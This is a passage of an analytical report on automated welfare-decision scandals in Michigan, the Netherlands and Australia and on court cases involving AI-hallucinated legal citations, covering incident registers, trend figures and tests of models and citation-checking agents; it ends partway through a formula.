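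The claimants in *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics*, a federal lawsuit over MiDAS, alleged that the system also averaged a person's earnings across a whole quarter and treated any difference from their weekly reports as evidence of dishonesty. Someone who worked only in the first month and truthfully reported no earnings afterward could appear dishonest. Robodebt, which began in Australia less than two years after MiDAS, used a similar shortcut.

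The state later reviewed 62,784 of the fraud findings. Software alone had made 40,195 of them, and the agency concluded that 85% of those were wrong. An employee had played some part in the other 22,589, of which 44% were wrong. Most accounts repeat the 93% error rate from an earlier count of 22,427 automatic findings.

These are some of the few real-world figures that compare decisions made with and without human involvement. They suggest that employees helped, but left a false accusation standing in almost half of the cases they handled. The comparison is not an experiment, and the cases that reached an employee may have differed from the start. The totals also don't distinguish an employee who opened the file and rang the employer from one who clicked a button. A reversed fraud finding didn't always mean that the agency had paid the person correctly, since an honest mistake can also cause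 an overpayment.

Claimants and a trade union sued in federal court in April 2015, and the agency stopped the automatic findings that August. Grant Bauserman and other claimants then sued the state for damages in *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency*. The state argued that they were too late because they had not acted within six months of the agency's notices. In 2019 the Michigan Supreme Court held that the six months ran from when the state took a person's money. The ruling mattered a great deal for people who had never seen the notice and learned of the accusation when a tax refund failed to arrive.

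In 2022 the same court ruled by four votes to three that people could seek damages from the state for violations of their constitutional right to due process. Michigan agreed to a $20 million settlement that October, seven years after the automatic findings ended. It had already refunded about $21 million.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The benefits office of the Dutch tax administration paid parents part of their childcare costs in advance and checked afterwards whether they were entitled to the money. From 2013 it used a statistical model to score applications for the risk of error or fraud. Officials reviewed the applications with the highest scores and could stop the payments while they asked for evidence.

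The model's indicators included whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. A parent without Dutch nationality could be fully entitled to the benefit if she lived in the country lawfully. The office removed the indicator in October 2018. The Dutch Data Protection Authority found in July 2020 that this use of nationality had been unlawful and discriminatory, and in December 2021 it fined the tax administration €2.75 million over its processing of nationality data.

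Amnesty International's 2021 report on the scandal, *Xenophobic Machines*, notes that the official who reviewed a high-scoring application received no information about why the score was high. The official therefore could not tell whether the score reflected a real irregularity or a foreign passport, but did know that the system had flagged the family as suspicious, which made a neutral review harder.

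The score selected families for scrutiny, but a legal rule caused most of the financial damage. If parents could not prove that they had paid their full share of the childcare costs, the office took back the whole year's benefit. Suppose that childcare cost €12,000, the benefit covered €10,000 and the parents could prove only €1,500 of their own €2,000. A proportional calculation would count €11,500 as paid and reduce the benefit to about €9,583, leaving €417 to repay. Under the all-or-nothing rule, the parents owed €10,000. Actual demands sometimes reached tens of thousands of euros over several years, and the office refused many families a normal payment plan because it had labelled their conduct deliberate or grossly negligent.

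Parents appealed, but for years the country's highest administrative court, part of the Council of State, accepted the tax administration's strict reading of the law. It changed its position only in October 2019, and later acknowledged that it had held to that reading for too long. The appeals offered little protection because the judges shared the tax administration's mistake, whereas in Robodebt the tribunal was right and the department ignored it.

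The tax administration had received warnings from inside and outside. In March 2017 Sandra Palmen, one of its legal advisers, wrote in a memo that it had acted wrongly towards a group of parents and should compensate them. Her superiors did not follow the advice, and the memo became public only in 2020. In August 2017 the National Ombudsman criticised the office's treatment of 232 families who had used the same childminding agency, and also called for compensation.

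A Dutch parliamentary committee questioned ministers and officials under oath in 2020. Its report, *Unprecedented Injustice*, published that December, concluded that the state had violated basic principles of the rule of law. The committee blamed the tax administration, the courts and Parliament, which had passed the strict legislation and pressed for action against fraud. The government resigned in January 2021. A second parliamentary inquiry, into fraud policy more widely, reported in February 2024 that the conditions for such a scandal still existed.

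The government had promised at least €30,000 to each parent it recognised as a victim. About 70,000 people applied. By 2025 the authorities had recognised roughly 40,000 of them, and many were still waiting for a decision on losses above the fixed sum. Compensation has been slow partly because the authorities had no single wrong figure to reverse and had to reconstruct, often from incomplete files, why officials had stopped a payment and what that had cost the family.

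### A changed law and an unchanged computer

In April 2022, Australia's Parliament changed "must" to "may" in its social security law on penalties for people who repeatedly miss tasks required for unemployment benefit, such as job searches and appointments. These penalties are part of a system called the Targeted Compliance Framework. Before the change, an official who found that a person had no reasonable excuse had to reduce or cancel the payment. Afterwards, the official also had to consider whether the penalty was appropriate, for example if the person had missed a morning appointment but turned up later the same day.

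The computer system did not change. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) explains that an official at Services Australia, the agency that pays benefits, still decided whether there was a reasonable excuse. As soon as the official recorded that there was none, the software cancelled the payment. Nobody considered whether cancellation was appropriate, and the system gave officials no opportunity to.

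An official had therefore taken part in every one of these decisions, and an auditor who asked whether an official had reviewed the case could truthfully have been told yes. But the official had answered only the first of the two questions the law required, and the software treated that answer as settling the second.

The Ombudsman traced the error to the drafting of the new law. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) intended the change to support existing practice and expected no new procedures. Its policy team assumed that its lawyers knew how the automation worked, while the lawyers assumed that the policy team understood what the new wording meant. Each group could reasonably have thought that the other had checked the new wording against the automation. False citations got through at K&L Gates and Haringey Law Centre because of the same assumption that someone else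 had checked.

In April 2021 one agency, Services Australia, did tell DEWR that it was "critically important" to meet about the removal of "must" and other parts of the draft. DEWR repeated that it did not intend to change any processes, and the Ombudsman found no sign that Services Australia pursued the matter. Services Australia accepted an answer about what DEWR intended, when the question was what the new law would require.

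Later quality checks could not easily find the problem either. Services Australia had staff who compared decisions with the legislation and internal policy, but they also believed that automatic cancellation was lawful. DEWR tested its software against its business rules, which could show that the software worked as designed but could miss an error in the design. The Ombudsman saw no assurance that anyone had tested those rules against the law.

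Outside lawyers noticed the problem in September 2023, while advising DEWR on something else. The department took almost six weeks to request formal advice, received a draft in March 2024 and stopped the cancellations on 4 July. The Ombudsman accepted that it was unclear whether DEWR should have stopped as soon as it heard of the risk, but thought the department knew enough to act once the draft arrived. He wrote that by waiting, DEWR appeared to have passed the risk to job seekers. Another 45 people then lost payments automatically under a related provision, which DEWR did not suspend until late September.

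The Robodebt Royal Commission had published its report on the dangers of automation in July 2023, two months before DEWR learned of the problem. Parliament had also ordered DEWR's secretary in 2022 to make a Digital Protections Framework, a set of safeguards for people dealing with automated employment services. DEWR had a draft, but after the Royal Commission the secretary deferred it to keep it consistent with the government's wider response.

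### Who lost payments and who has received compensation

The Commonwealth Ombudsman's follow-up report, *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025), counts 985 unlawful decisions affecting 964 people. That is a tiny number compared with Robodebt, but each decision cost someone four weeks of income that was already below a common estimate of the poverty line. Many of those affected were people for whom an official's discretion might have mattered most. First Nations people made up 46% of those affected, compared with an average of 16% of the people using the employment service, and 24% of those affected had at least one recorded vulnerability, such as mental illness or homelessness.

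By 1 December 2025 the government had repaid A$872,963.80 to 604 people, an average of about A$1,445 each. The Ombudsman still called its approach unfair, because people seeking more had to find old records to prove what the agency's error had cost them. Robodebt's victims had faced a similar demand for payslips.

The 964 may be a small part of the total. DEWR found that the software had also cancelled payments about two days too early when people failed to get back in touch after a suspension, because it had counted the four weeks from the wrong notice. According to DEWR's *Compensation for cancellation of income support payments under the Targeted Compliance Framework*, people can claim for such cancellations from as far back as December 2020. The department began inviting claims in October 2026. People must still apply, but a written statement will usually be enough to claim the lost benefit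 itself, so the process requires less evidence than the one the Ombudsman criticised.

Also in October 2026, DEWR restarted two of the suspended powers, including cancellation for failing to get back in touch. The Antipoverty Centre (2026), in *Advocacy organisations alarmed by return of Centrelink payment cancellations*, objected that the department had not shown that its new process was lawful. The group says officials cancelled more than 80,000 payments under these rules in a single year before the pause. That figure covers all cancellations, wrongful or not, but it gives an idea of how many people a remaining fault could affect.

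The power that produced the 964 cases is still suspended. In *Update on work to return the Targeted Compliance Framework to lawful administration* (2026), DEWR's secretary, Simon Duggan, promised that the remaining penalties would stay paused until safeguards for human decision-making were in place. DEWR expects the penalties to resume in early 2027. Its Digital Protections Framework was still a draft after a public consultation in September 2026, more than four years after Parliament required it. The Ombudsman had also supported his conclusions with Deloitte's review of the software, the review in which Rudge found invented sources.

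### From warning to stop

The table gives the main warnings for each system and the time that passed before the unlawful practice ended.

| System | Unlawful practice | Warnings | Time until it stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | Averaging, July 2015 to November 2019 | Staff doubts and legal advice in 2014; public criticism in late 2016; tribunal rulings from 2017 | About five years after the legal advice |
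| MiDAS | Automatic fraud findings, October 2013 to August 2015 | Federal lawsuit in April 2015 | About four months after the lawsuit |
| Dutch childcare benefits | Nationality indicator, until October 2018; all-or-nothing recovery, until October 2019 | Internal legal memo in March 2017; National Ombudsman in August 2017 | About 19 months after the memo for the indicator; 31 months for all-or-nothing recovery |
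| Targeted Compliance Framework | Cancellation without discretion, April 2022 to July 2024 | Query from Services Australia in April 2021; outside lawyers in September 2023; draft advice in March 2024 | Almost ten months after the outside lawyers' warning |

The Robodebt advice and the Palmen memo were written legal opinions on the exact point at issue, and officials could understand them without hindsight. Still, hindsight makes these warnings look clearer than they were. An inquiry starts from a known disaster and works back through the files, so it finds the people who turned out to be right. A large department also receives many objections that come to nothing, and nobody publishes a report about those.

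Knowing about the problem was seldom enough to end it. Michigan stopped within months of a lawsuit, the Australian government gave up averaging when it faced a judgment, and the Dutch rule ended when the highest court reversed its position. Staff, tribunals and ombudsmen had less effect because a department could disagree with them or wait. DEWR is a partial exception because it stopped on legal advice alone, but only after it had kept cancelling payments for months.

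### What carries over to language models

Several of these failures do not depend on how the software works. An office that uses a language model to draft refusals can also leave the recipient to find the mistakes, correct only the files of people who complain, and treat an official's click as proof of review. The Dutch reviewers had a conclusion but no means of telling how the machine reached it. Anyone who receives a language model's draft without its sources is in the same position. A later section describes experiments that test how officials behave in this situation.

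Errors in bulk automated decisions differ from errors made with generative AI because a single legal flaw can affect many decisions. One well-argued case could show that hundreds of thousands of Robodebt debts had no legal basis, and DEWR could find its 985 unlawful decisions by listing every cancellation under one provision between two dates. The Victorian child protection department had no such list when it searched its files for signs of ChatGPT use.

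However, a hallucination can be easier to spot in a single document than a faulty rule. A lawyer who looks up an invented case will not find it. The woman in the averaging example would receive a letter with correct arithmetic and a genuine income figure from the tax office, and she would notice the mistake only if she knew how the law defines income. Officials would not find the mistake by comparing her letter with a thousand others, because the letters would all be consistent.

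The distinction is less sharp in practice. The Dutch model combined a common bias with thousands of separate human decisions, which is one reason its victims have been so hard to compensate. A language model can also make the same error in every letter if an office gives it a standing instruction that misstates the law. The office could then trace the legal mistake through its records, as DEWR did, but it would still have to check each letter for anything the model had made up.

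## Incident registers: how many cases, whose, and whether they are falling

Several researchers keep registers of judgments in which a court noticed an error caused by a language model. Nearly every published figure on how common the problem is comes from these registers. Australia's employment department was able to list its 985 unlawful decisions, but nobody can list every error that language models have caused.

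### How the largest register works

Damien Charlotin, who teaches legal data analysis at the Paris business school HEC, started his database of AI hallucination cases in April 2025, when he realised how little data existed. By 23 November 2026 he had identified 2,334 cases (Robert, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, 2026). He finds them through referrals, targeted searches and software that extracts and tags the details. His coverage is strongest for the United States, where court records are easier to get. In April 2026 about 800 of his roughly 1,200 cases came from American courts (OPB, *Penalties stack up as AI spreads through the legal system*, 2026).

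Charlotin generally includes a decision only if it discusses the use of AI in more than a passing reference and the court found or implied that a party relied on hallucinated material. An accusation by the other side is not enough. He also includes some decisions in which somebody alleged the use of AI but nobody confirmed it, which he describes as a judgment call. He does not try to track all fake citations or all uses of AI in court.

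Each entry is one decision, so a brief with twenty invented cases counts once, and a lawsuit can appear again if the problem recurs. One plaintiff suing the city of Rio Rancho has a second entry, marked "Warning (again)". A fake case is not listed if the judge ignores it without mentioning it, or if the lawyer withdraws the brief before anyone rules on it.

In a copy of the register from late May 2026, 39 of the 50 most recent entries listed the AI tool as "Implied", and only six named a product. This suggests that in most of these cases the court inferred AI use from the errors themselves.

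### Testing the decline in 2026

The number of cases in the register rose quickly in 2025, and Charlotin told OPB in April 2026 that the rate was still increasing. However, the quarterly figures that Robert reported in November indicate that the rate was falling. The daily averages below assume that the last figure covers the period up to the date of the article.

| Period in 2026 | Cases | Days | Cases per day |
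|---|---|---|---|
| January to March | 462 | 90 | 5.1 |
| April to June | 435 | 91 | 4.8 |
| July to September | 376 | 92 | 4.1 |
| 1 October to 23 November | 117 | 54 | 2.2 |

The drop from 376 to 117 looks larger than it is because the last quarter was little more than half over. At the same pace, the quarter would end at about 200, still far below the previous one.

Charlotin lists cases by the date of the ruling, and the quarterly figures almost certainly use that date too. If they used the date he added each case, his total would have been 1,406 at the end of March, but days later OPB put it at just over 1,200. A ruling can come long after the faulty document is filed. In *Leiske*, the firm filed its brief in January and the judge imposed the penalty in November. A fall in rulings over the summer therefore partly reflects what people filed in the spring or earlier.

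Charlotin also adds many rulings late, which makes recent months look quieter than they were. The late-May copy of his register contained 1,522 cases. By November it contained 1,841 cases decided by the end of June, 319 more. If June accounted for a third of its quarter, or 145 cases, the other 174 were older rulings he had not yet found in May. The third quarter is only 59 cases below the second, so late additions could still erase that part of the decline.

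Late additions are a less convincing explanation for the autumn figures. The May copy already had 49 rulings from the ten days up to 29 May, almost five a day. In November the average since the start of October was 2.2 a day, even though Charlotin had already had several weeks to find the October rulings. Unless he had become much slower at adding cases, courts were producing fewer of the decisions he looks for.

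The count could also fall because searches stop finding cases. *Handling Hallucinations*, a June 2026 post by UNC Law Library, describes how a Westlaw alert for tracking these cases stopped working because the company had reworded its warning about invented citations. LexisNexis was changing its own warning at the time. The post appeared just before the first large drop in Charlotin's figures. There is no evidence that his searches depended on either warning, but anyone who relied on the old wording would have found fewer cases even if the number had not fallen.

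The number of rulings probably fell in the second half of 2026, but it is too early to say by how much.

*Who Checks the Citations?*, the Princeton paper from June 2026, nevertheless reported steady growth. Liu and colleagues plotted a cumulative total, which can grow more slowly but cannot fall. They also merged their own search results with Charlotin's data, so their figures do not independently confirm his. They were still right that the number of cases grew from year to year. The four figures for 2026 add up to 1,390, against 944 for all earlier years combined, so 2026 had already set a record even as the quarterly numbers declined.

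### Better models or less visible errors

Charlotin mainly credits improved models and tools, telling Robert that hallucinations are "mostly a technical issue". This explanation would fit a gradual decline, since users move to newer products at different times. The tests in the next section give it only mixed support, because newer models did not consistently invent fewer cases.

Another view is that subtler errors are replacing the fake cases. Calvert (2026), in *A Ceaseless Struggle*, cites a February observation by the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, that the problem now often takes the form of false quotations or false statements of law. Demir (2026), in *Commit or Abstain?*, examined a snapshot of a public tracker and found that in 933 of 2,203 matters (42%), somebody had cited a real authority for something it does not support. Because this total covers several years, it cannot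 show whether the share is rising.

The entries suggest why such a shift would be hard to see. In the late-May copy of Charlotin's register, 42 of the 50 most recent entries involved something fabricated, and many of those also listed misquotations or misrepresented cases. Only six listed misquotation or misrepresentation alone. A fake case is easy to find, and a judge who finds one has a reason to read the other authorities closely. If models stop inventing cases but still misdescribe real ones, fewer judges will have that reason, and the count could fall even if the briefs are no more accurate.

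Both explanations may be partly right. Separating them would require checking every citation against its source in a random sample of briefs from each quarter, including briefs nobody had challenged. Until someone does that, the decline is better evidence of a fall in invented cases than of a fall in misrepresented ones.

### Who appears in the registers

Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford, used Charlotin's data in *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* (2025) to find out which American lawyers were being caught. She took the cases involving lawyers or paralegals up to early October 2025, removed three that did not belong and read the orders in the remaining 114. These cases involved 129 firms and public offices, since some cases involved several firms.

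Half of the firms were solo practices, and another 40% had two to 25 lawyers. Only two had more than 1,000 lawyers, including K&L Gates from the *Lacey* case. The faulty document came from the plaintiff's side in 64 cases and the defendant's in 35. Five lawyers appeared more than once, including one whom courts criticised in four cases within 30 days.

Only 34 of the 114 cases identified the tool. ChatGPT appeared in 18 of them, followed by Westlaw's AI products in six and Claude in five. Because no tool was named in the other 80 cases, these numbers are weak evidence of what lawyers were using and even weaker evidence of which product was most likely to produce errors.

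The 90% share for solo and small firms also does not establish that they make more errors per document than large firms, because Pfefferkorn had no figures for how many documents each size of firm files. If solo and small firms submit 90% of all documents filed by lawyers, they would account for 90% of the incidents even if they were exactly as careful as large firms. If they submit only 60%, they get caught six times as often per document (90/60 divided by 10/40). A higher error rate would be plausible, since a lawyer working alone has no colleague to check her work.

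Most of the people in the registers are not lawyers. Pfefferkorn set aside 160 American cases involving self-represented litigants, more than the 114 she analysed. Liu and colleagues found that the share of self-represented litigants has grown every year.

The picture is similar in Britain. The barrister Matthew Lee knew of only two or three cases in February 2025, but his tracker reached 100 entries in October 2026. Lee (2026), in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, provisionally classifies 64% of the entries as involving litigants in person, the British term for people without a lawyer, though his category also includes lawyers representing themselves and companies without representation. Another 18% involve lawyers or their firms, and the rest are mixed or unclear. Employment tribunals account for 24% of the entries and the High Court for 17%.

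Lee's list includes suspected and disputed cases as well as confirmed ones, and he warns that a case's inclusion does not establish that anyone used AI. He also points out that his percentages describe the cases he collected, not the error rates of different groups.

A separate search by the Bureau of Investigative Journalism found at least 25 affected cases in England and Wales in 2026. Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026), relaying the Guardian's report, says the Bureau searched published judgments for undisclosed AI use or other problems with AI tools. The Bureau's total includes the victim's statement in the Gibson case, which involved no invented authority. Lee's 100 and the Bureau's 25 therefore differ in what they count, as well as in period and territory, so one should not be subtracted from the other.

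### Whether 2,334 is a large number

"I don't think there are that many cases, all things considered," Charlotin told Robert. He has also developed a citation checker, so he might have had an interest in saying the problem was bigger.

Clio, a company that sells AI tools to lawyers, has tried to turn the count into a rate. Its *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings* (2026) divides about 955 documented American cases of AI hallucinations by the roughly 40 million court cases filed since January 2023 to get one in 41,000. Clio acknowledges that the real number of hallucinations is almost certainly higher, because some go unnoticed, and that most of the 40 million cases may have involved no AI. Many lawsuits, such as uncontested debt claims, also end without anyone submitting a legal argument that could contain a fake case.

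These caveats can change the result greatly. If AI had helped to draft documents in a fifth of the cases, and courts had noticed one hallucination in ten, the rate among the AI-assisted cases would be about one in 840. Both assumptions are invented for illustration, but nobody has measured what share of hallucinations courts notice, so Clio's figure can't show that hallucinations are rare among people who use these tools.

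There is better evidence on how many people use AI to draft court filings. *Detection Objection*, a paper by Stanford researchers, examined 127,518 complaints, the documents that open a civil lawsuit, from four county courts in California and Oklahoma between 2020 and 2026. According to Stanford HAI's summary, *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses*, the share of complaints with signs of AI-assisted drafting rose from almost none in 2022 to more than a third of those examined in Santa Clara County in 2026. KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers* (2026) reports that the share was also above a third in San Francisco, and that both counties' figures exclude debt collection cases.

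This was difficult to measure because software that detects AI-written text looks for typical features of style, and legal documents are full of stock phrases and use a narrow vocabulary. Depending on the settings, one detector classified between 10% and 98% of the same Santa Clara complaints as AI-written. The researchers therefore built a set of known examples from Charlotin's register, where fake citations had revealed the use of AI, and added carefully chosen comparison documents. They then estimated how many new complaints were more like the filings with fake citations than like filings from before ChatGPT. Stanford HAI considers the estimates conservative. If a lawyer thoroughly rewrote a model's draft, the filing would probably not look much like those in Charlotin's register.

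Focal News' *Stanford Study Finds AI Use in Bay Area Civil Lawsuits Surged* (2026) reports that the share of complaints with signs of AI rose from 19% in 2024 to 72% in 2026 among self-represented litigants in Santa Clara. Among complaints filed by lawyers, the share was about a third. Self-represented people may therefore dominate the registers partly because more of them draft with AI, regardless of how well they check the result. Pfefferkorn, who was not involved in the Stanford study, cautioned that using AI implies nothing about a document's quality.

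Self-represented litigants also account for a growing share of lawsuits. *Pro Se Automation*, a working paper by Anand Shah and Joshua Levy, uses records of about 4.6 million federal civil cases, excluding those brought by prisoners. TechSpot reports that the share of cases without a lawyer, long around 11%, reached 16.8% in the 2025 financial year. Shah and Levy also ran a detector on 1,600 complaints, which flagged more than 18% of those from 2026 as probably containing AI text. That figure is less certain than the rise in cases without a lawyer. According to Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, detectors are less accurate on subjects they haven't been tested on, and wrongly flag non-native English speakers more often than others.

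None of these studies measures errors. A complaint mainly sets out facts and claims and may cite few cases or none, so a rise in AI-written complaints need not bring an equal rise in invented precedents. AI use is also spreading among lawyers. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) cites a survey in which 96% of summer associates, law students working temporarily at firms, used AI at work in 2026, up from 80% the year before. If more people drafted with AI in 2026 while courts reported fewer hallucinations, reported hallucinations per AI-assisted document must have fallen faster than Charlotin's totals. This is the best argument for his view that the tools have improved, but it holds only if courts still notice errors as often as they did before.

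### A fake case that may not have come from AI

On 4 December 2026 the Nebraska Supreme Court decided *State v. Smith*, a criminal appeal in which the defence brief cited two cases that do not exist. According to Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #22* (2026), the lawyer admitted that she had not checked the citations properly and could not explain where they came from. She denied using generative AI to write that part of the brief. The court removed the citations and the arguments that relied on them, and referred her to its disciplinary counsel. It did not decide how the cases got into the brief, because lawyers must verify their citations whether or not they use AI.

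A company called Axis Intelligence nevertheless included the case among the 48 entries in its tracker of AI failures. Its summary correctly reported the lawyer's denial, but the entry listed the AI system as "generative artificial intelligence". The company's published rules exclude judgments that identify false citations without establishing their origin. It screens judgments with a text search and a model that must produce an exact quotation from the judgment, though editors can also add entries themselves. Newsroom America could not find out which step had failed. An exact quotation proves only that the words are in the judgment, not that they support the entry.

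A lawyer's denial is weak evidence that AI wasn't used, since Renfer and others denied or concealed their use of it until a judge pressed them. An invented citation doesn't prove that AI was used, since Liu and colleagues found a federal court in Puerto Rico discussing one in 2009, long before language models could have written it. Such cases were rare then, so AI is the more likely explanation for a new one, but a register that counts likely cases as established will overstate what the courts have found.

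Lee's rules would let him list *State v. Smith* as suspected if it were British, and Charlotin could arguably include it under his exception. Either approach is reasonable as long as people who reuse the data keep the distinction between confirmed and suspected AI use, but they don't always do so. Stanford HAI describes the hallucination cases behind its detector as ones where "we *know* AI must have been used", although Charlotin says he includes some in which nobody confirmed it. A few wrong entries among nearly 1,000 documents would probably not change the Stanford estimates much. They matter more to the lawyers concerned, whose names may stay on a public list of AI failures even though no court attributed their errors to AI.

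## Controlled tests of the tools that write and check citations

In an experiment, researchers can check every citation a model produces and calculate its error rate, which can't be calculated from the registers. They can also measure how many false citations a checking tool misses.

### How often ChatGPT invented cases

Liu and colleagues started with filings in which courts had found hallucinations and wrote 92 prompts that could have produced similar documents. One prompt was for an objection to a judge's recommendation that a woman be required to pay court fees. It included details of her finances and a request for relevant cases. They gave the prompts to eight models, each of which had been the default in the free version of ChatGPT at some point between late 2023 and late 2025. They then looked up more than 8,000 citations in CourtListener and Westlaw.

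The researchers counted a citation as hallucinated if the case did not exist or if its name and number belonged to different cases. By this definition, about 25% of the citations from the early GPT-3.5 models were hallucinated. The rate fell to 1.23% for the best model of mid-2024, a version of GPT-4o, but rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1. These figures understate the problem, because the researchers did not check whether the real cases supported the arguments.

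Later models also cited more cases per document, and more obscure ones. Other courts had typically cited the cases in GPT-3.5's drafts more than 500 times, but the median was 105 citations for the cases one GPT-4o model used. A less famous case may fit the argument better, but it takes longer to verify and is more likely to be missing from free databases.

Newer models have since replaced all eight, and the best of them invented almost no statute sections in a November 2026 test. *NitiBench+* (Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot, 2026) put 500 questions based on Thai court decisions to 33 models. In one part, the models had to answer from memory, and the researchers checked whether each statute section the models cited existed. Claude Fable 5.1 cited 6,157 sections and invented none. Claude Fable 5.2 invented one of 4,940, and GPT-6.1 Terra invented about 0.2%. The weakest model,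 a small one whose weights anyone can download, invented 53%.

This supports Charlotin's view that better models explain the recent fall in court cases, but statutes are easier to cite than precedents. If an act has 200 sections, every number from 1 to 200 refers to a real provision, so a wrong guess can still pass a check that the provision exists. A guessed case name, volume and page will almost never match a real case. *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam* (2026), which tested older models such as OpenAI's o3, found that 66.9% of the references to precedents were hallucinations, compared with 14.8% of the references to laws.

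Models also do badly when they have to recall a particular case. *LegalCiteBench* (2026) tested 21 models without access to sources, and the strongest scored below 7 out of 100 at finding or completing the right citation. On the tasks that required recalling a case, 20 of the models gave a misleading answer more than 94% of the time. Misleading answers could include real but wrong cases as well as invented ones, so this figure isn't the rate at which models invented cases. Nobody seems to have repeated the Princeton drafting experiment with the models of late 2026, so those models' error rate for American case law in a typical brief is unknown.

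### Research products for lawyers

The best-known test of commercial legal research tools, *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025), is now mainly of historical interest. The researchers asked three such tools and GPT-4 more than 200 legal questions and reviewed the answers by hand. All three tools used retrieval, which an executive at Westlaw's parent company had claimed reduced hallucinations in the company's product "to nearly zero". Westlaw's tool hallucinated in about 33% of its answers and was accurate in 42%, compared with 17% and 65% for Lexis+ AI. Ask Practical Law AI gave incomplete answers to more than 60% of the questions.

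An answer counted as hallucinated if it contained anything false or cited a source that did not support its claim. Lexis+ AI applied the "undue burden" test for abortion laws from *Casey*, a real case that the Supreme Court had overruled. Longer answers have more room for such mistakes. LawSites' *In redo of its study Stanford finds Westlaw's AI hallucinates at double* (2024) gives the average length as 350 words for Westlaw and 219 for Lexis, which the researchers thought might partly explain the gap in hallucination rates. The 33% is a share of answers, so it can't be compared with GPT-5.1's 6.57%, which is a share of citations and covers only the crudest errors.

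beSpacific's *"Hallucinations" by West and Lexis AI?* (2026) advises reading the study with caution because the companies have changed their products since then. The same post cites *U.S. v. Farris*, in which a federal appeals court found errors in a brief prepared with Westlaw's CoCounsel, apparently after August 2025. Demir cites a ruling from October 2026 about filings whose author admitted taking legal propositions from a Westlaw AI tool without confirming them. The two cases show that lawyers still file unchecked output from these products, but not how often the output is wrong. No later independent test of the products appears to exist.

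The closest substitute is a test of systems that researchers built. In *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?*, Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026) combined two search methods with four language models, the newest being GPT-5. They asked the systems 317 questions about the EU's data protection regulation and Luxembourg's civil code, and split each answer into factual claims. Between 8% and 48% of the answers contained at least one claim that the evidence contradicted or did not support. With GPT-5, the share still ranged from 8% to 36%, depending on the search method and the body of law. A vendor's use of a good model is therefore only limited evidence that its product is reliable.

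### The chance of a fake in a 20-citation brief

Error rates per citation can look reassuringly low, but a brief contains many citations. If each has the same probability *p* of being fake, and the errors are independent of one another, the probability that a brief with 20 citations contains at least one fake is

1 − (1 − p)^20

If errors are independent, the chance that a brief with 20 citations contains at least one false citation is about 22% (1 − 0.9877^20) at the 1.23% error rate of the best mid-2024 model. At GPT-5.1's 6.57% rate, the chance is 74%, so a lawyer who filed its drafts unchecked would usually submit at least one false citation per brief, even though fewer than 7% of the citations were false.

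Real errors are not independent, however. The citations in a brief concern the same dispute, so if the point of law is obscure or has little support, the model will lack genuine authorities for several of them at once. A user who keeps asking for more cases, as Schwartz did in *Mata*, makes this worse. The model also continues from what it has already written, so an invented precedent near the start can lead to further inventions that fit it.

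The results from Das and colleagues show this clustering. One of their weaker systems made 154 unsupported claims in 168 answers about the civil code, which had around six claims each. If the errors had been scattered at random, about 63% of the answers would have contained at least one. Only 46% did, because 21 answers contained 75 of the errors.

Clustering means that fewer briefs contain fake citations, but those that do contain more of them. In the most extreme case, where either all of a brief's citations are fake or none are, an error rate of 6.57% would affect only 6.57% of briefs. The true share for GPT-5.1 should be somewhere between that and 74%, but the Princeton paper does not give enough detail to narrow the range. Clustering is also a reason to check every other citation after finding one invented case, which the lawyers in *Lacey* failed to do.

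### How well software finds false citations

Liu and colleagues also tested whether AI could check citations. They took 1,000 excerpts from federal appeal briefs filed between 2012 and 2021, before lawyers could have drafted them with ChatGPT, and planted errors in half of them. They added 300 statements about real cases that language models had written for an earlier study, only 42 of which were accurate. The resulting 1,300 entries contain 4,499 citations, of which 1,107 are false in one of the five ways described earlier.

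The checker is an agent, a language model that takes a series of actions and chooses each one based on the last. It lists the citations, quotations and legal claims in an excerpt and marks each as correct, hallucinated or pending. It can look up a citation in CourtListener, open the opinion and search its text, or search the wider web, and it updates its list after every step. The researchers limited it to 30 steps per excerpt.

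With GPT-5 as its model, the agent found 84.4% of the planted errors (its recall) and took 15.3 steps on average. Without the agent's tools, GPT-5 found 58.2%. The table compares the agent's recall with that of Claude Code, Anthropic's commercial agent, running Claude Opus 4.8. Both models now have successors.

| Type of error | GPT-5 agent | Claude Code with Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Non-existent case | 100% | 93.5% |
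| Mismatched name | 100% | 83.8% |
| Wrong page | 52.8% | 3.6% |
| Misquotation | 95.2% | 71.7% |
| Misrepresented holding | 83.2% | 66.4% |

The perfect score for non-existent cases probably flatters the agent. To make sure that these citations were false, the researchers used series of court reports that do not exist, such as a fourth series of the *California Reporter*. Language models often choose a real series and a plausible number. In the drafting experiment, one cited "In re Grand Jury Subpoenas, 995 F.2d 348", a number that belongs to *Malcolm v. National Gypsum Co.*

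Paywalls largely explain the poor results for page numbers. About a fifth of the opinions that the agents retrieved had no usable text or no page numbers, and a single query to a commercial database can cost up to $100. Paywalls also cause false alarms. The test included 132 genuine citations that a CourtListener lookup could not find. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 66% of them as hallucinated, while GPT-5 flagged 25% and Claude Code about 11%. GPT-5 often found other evidence that a case was real, such as a later judgment that cited it, or left the question open.

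The researchers planted no errors in citations missing from CourtListener, so the test cannot show how well an agent would catch a false description of a case available only behind a paywall. The excerpts were also short, with a median of two citations, while the longest brief the researchers collected has more than 1,000. Even so, GPT-5 ran out of steps in 29.5% of the tests, partly because it repeated searches that had already failed.

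The agent found more than ten mistakes that human lawyers made in the original briefs, such as "216 F.3d 659" instead of "276 F.3d 659". Running a checker before filing could therefore be useful even to lawyers who never draft with AI.

### Most alarms could be false

Recall is only half of what a user needs to know, because a tool that flagged every citation would have perfect recall. The paper's abstract gives GPT-5's F1 score, 55.0%, which combines precision P and recall R in a single number:

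F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Solving for precision gives

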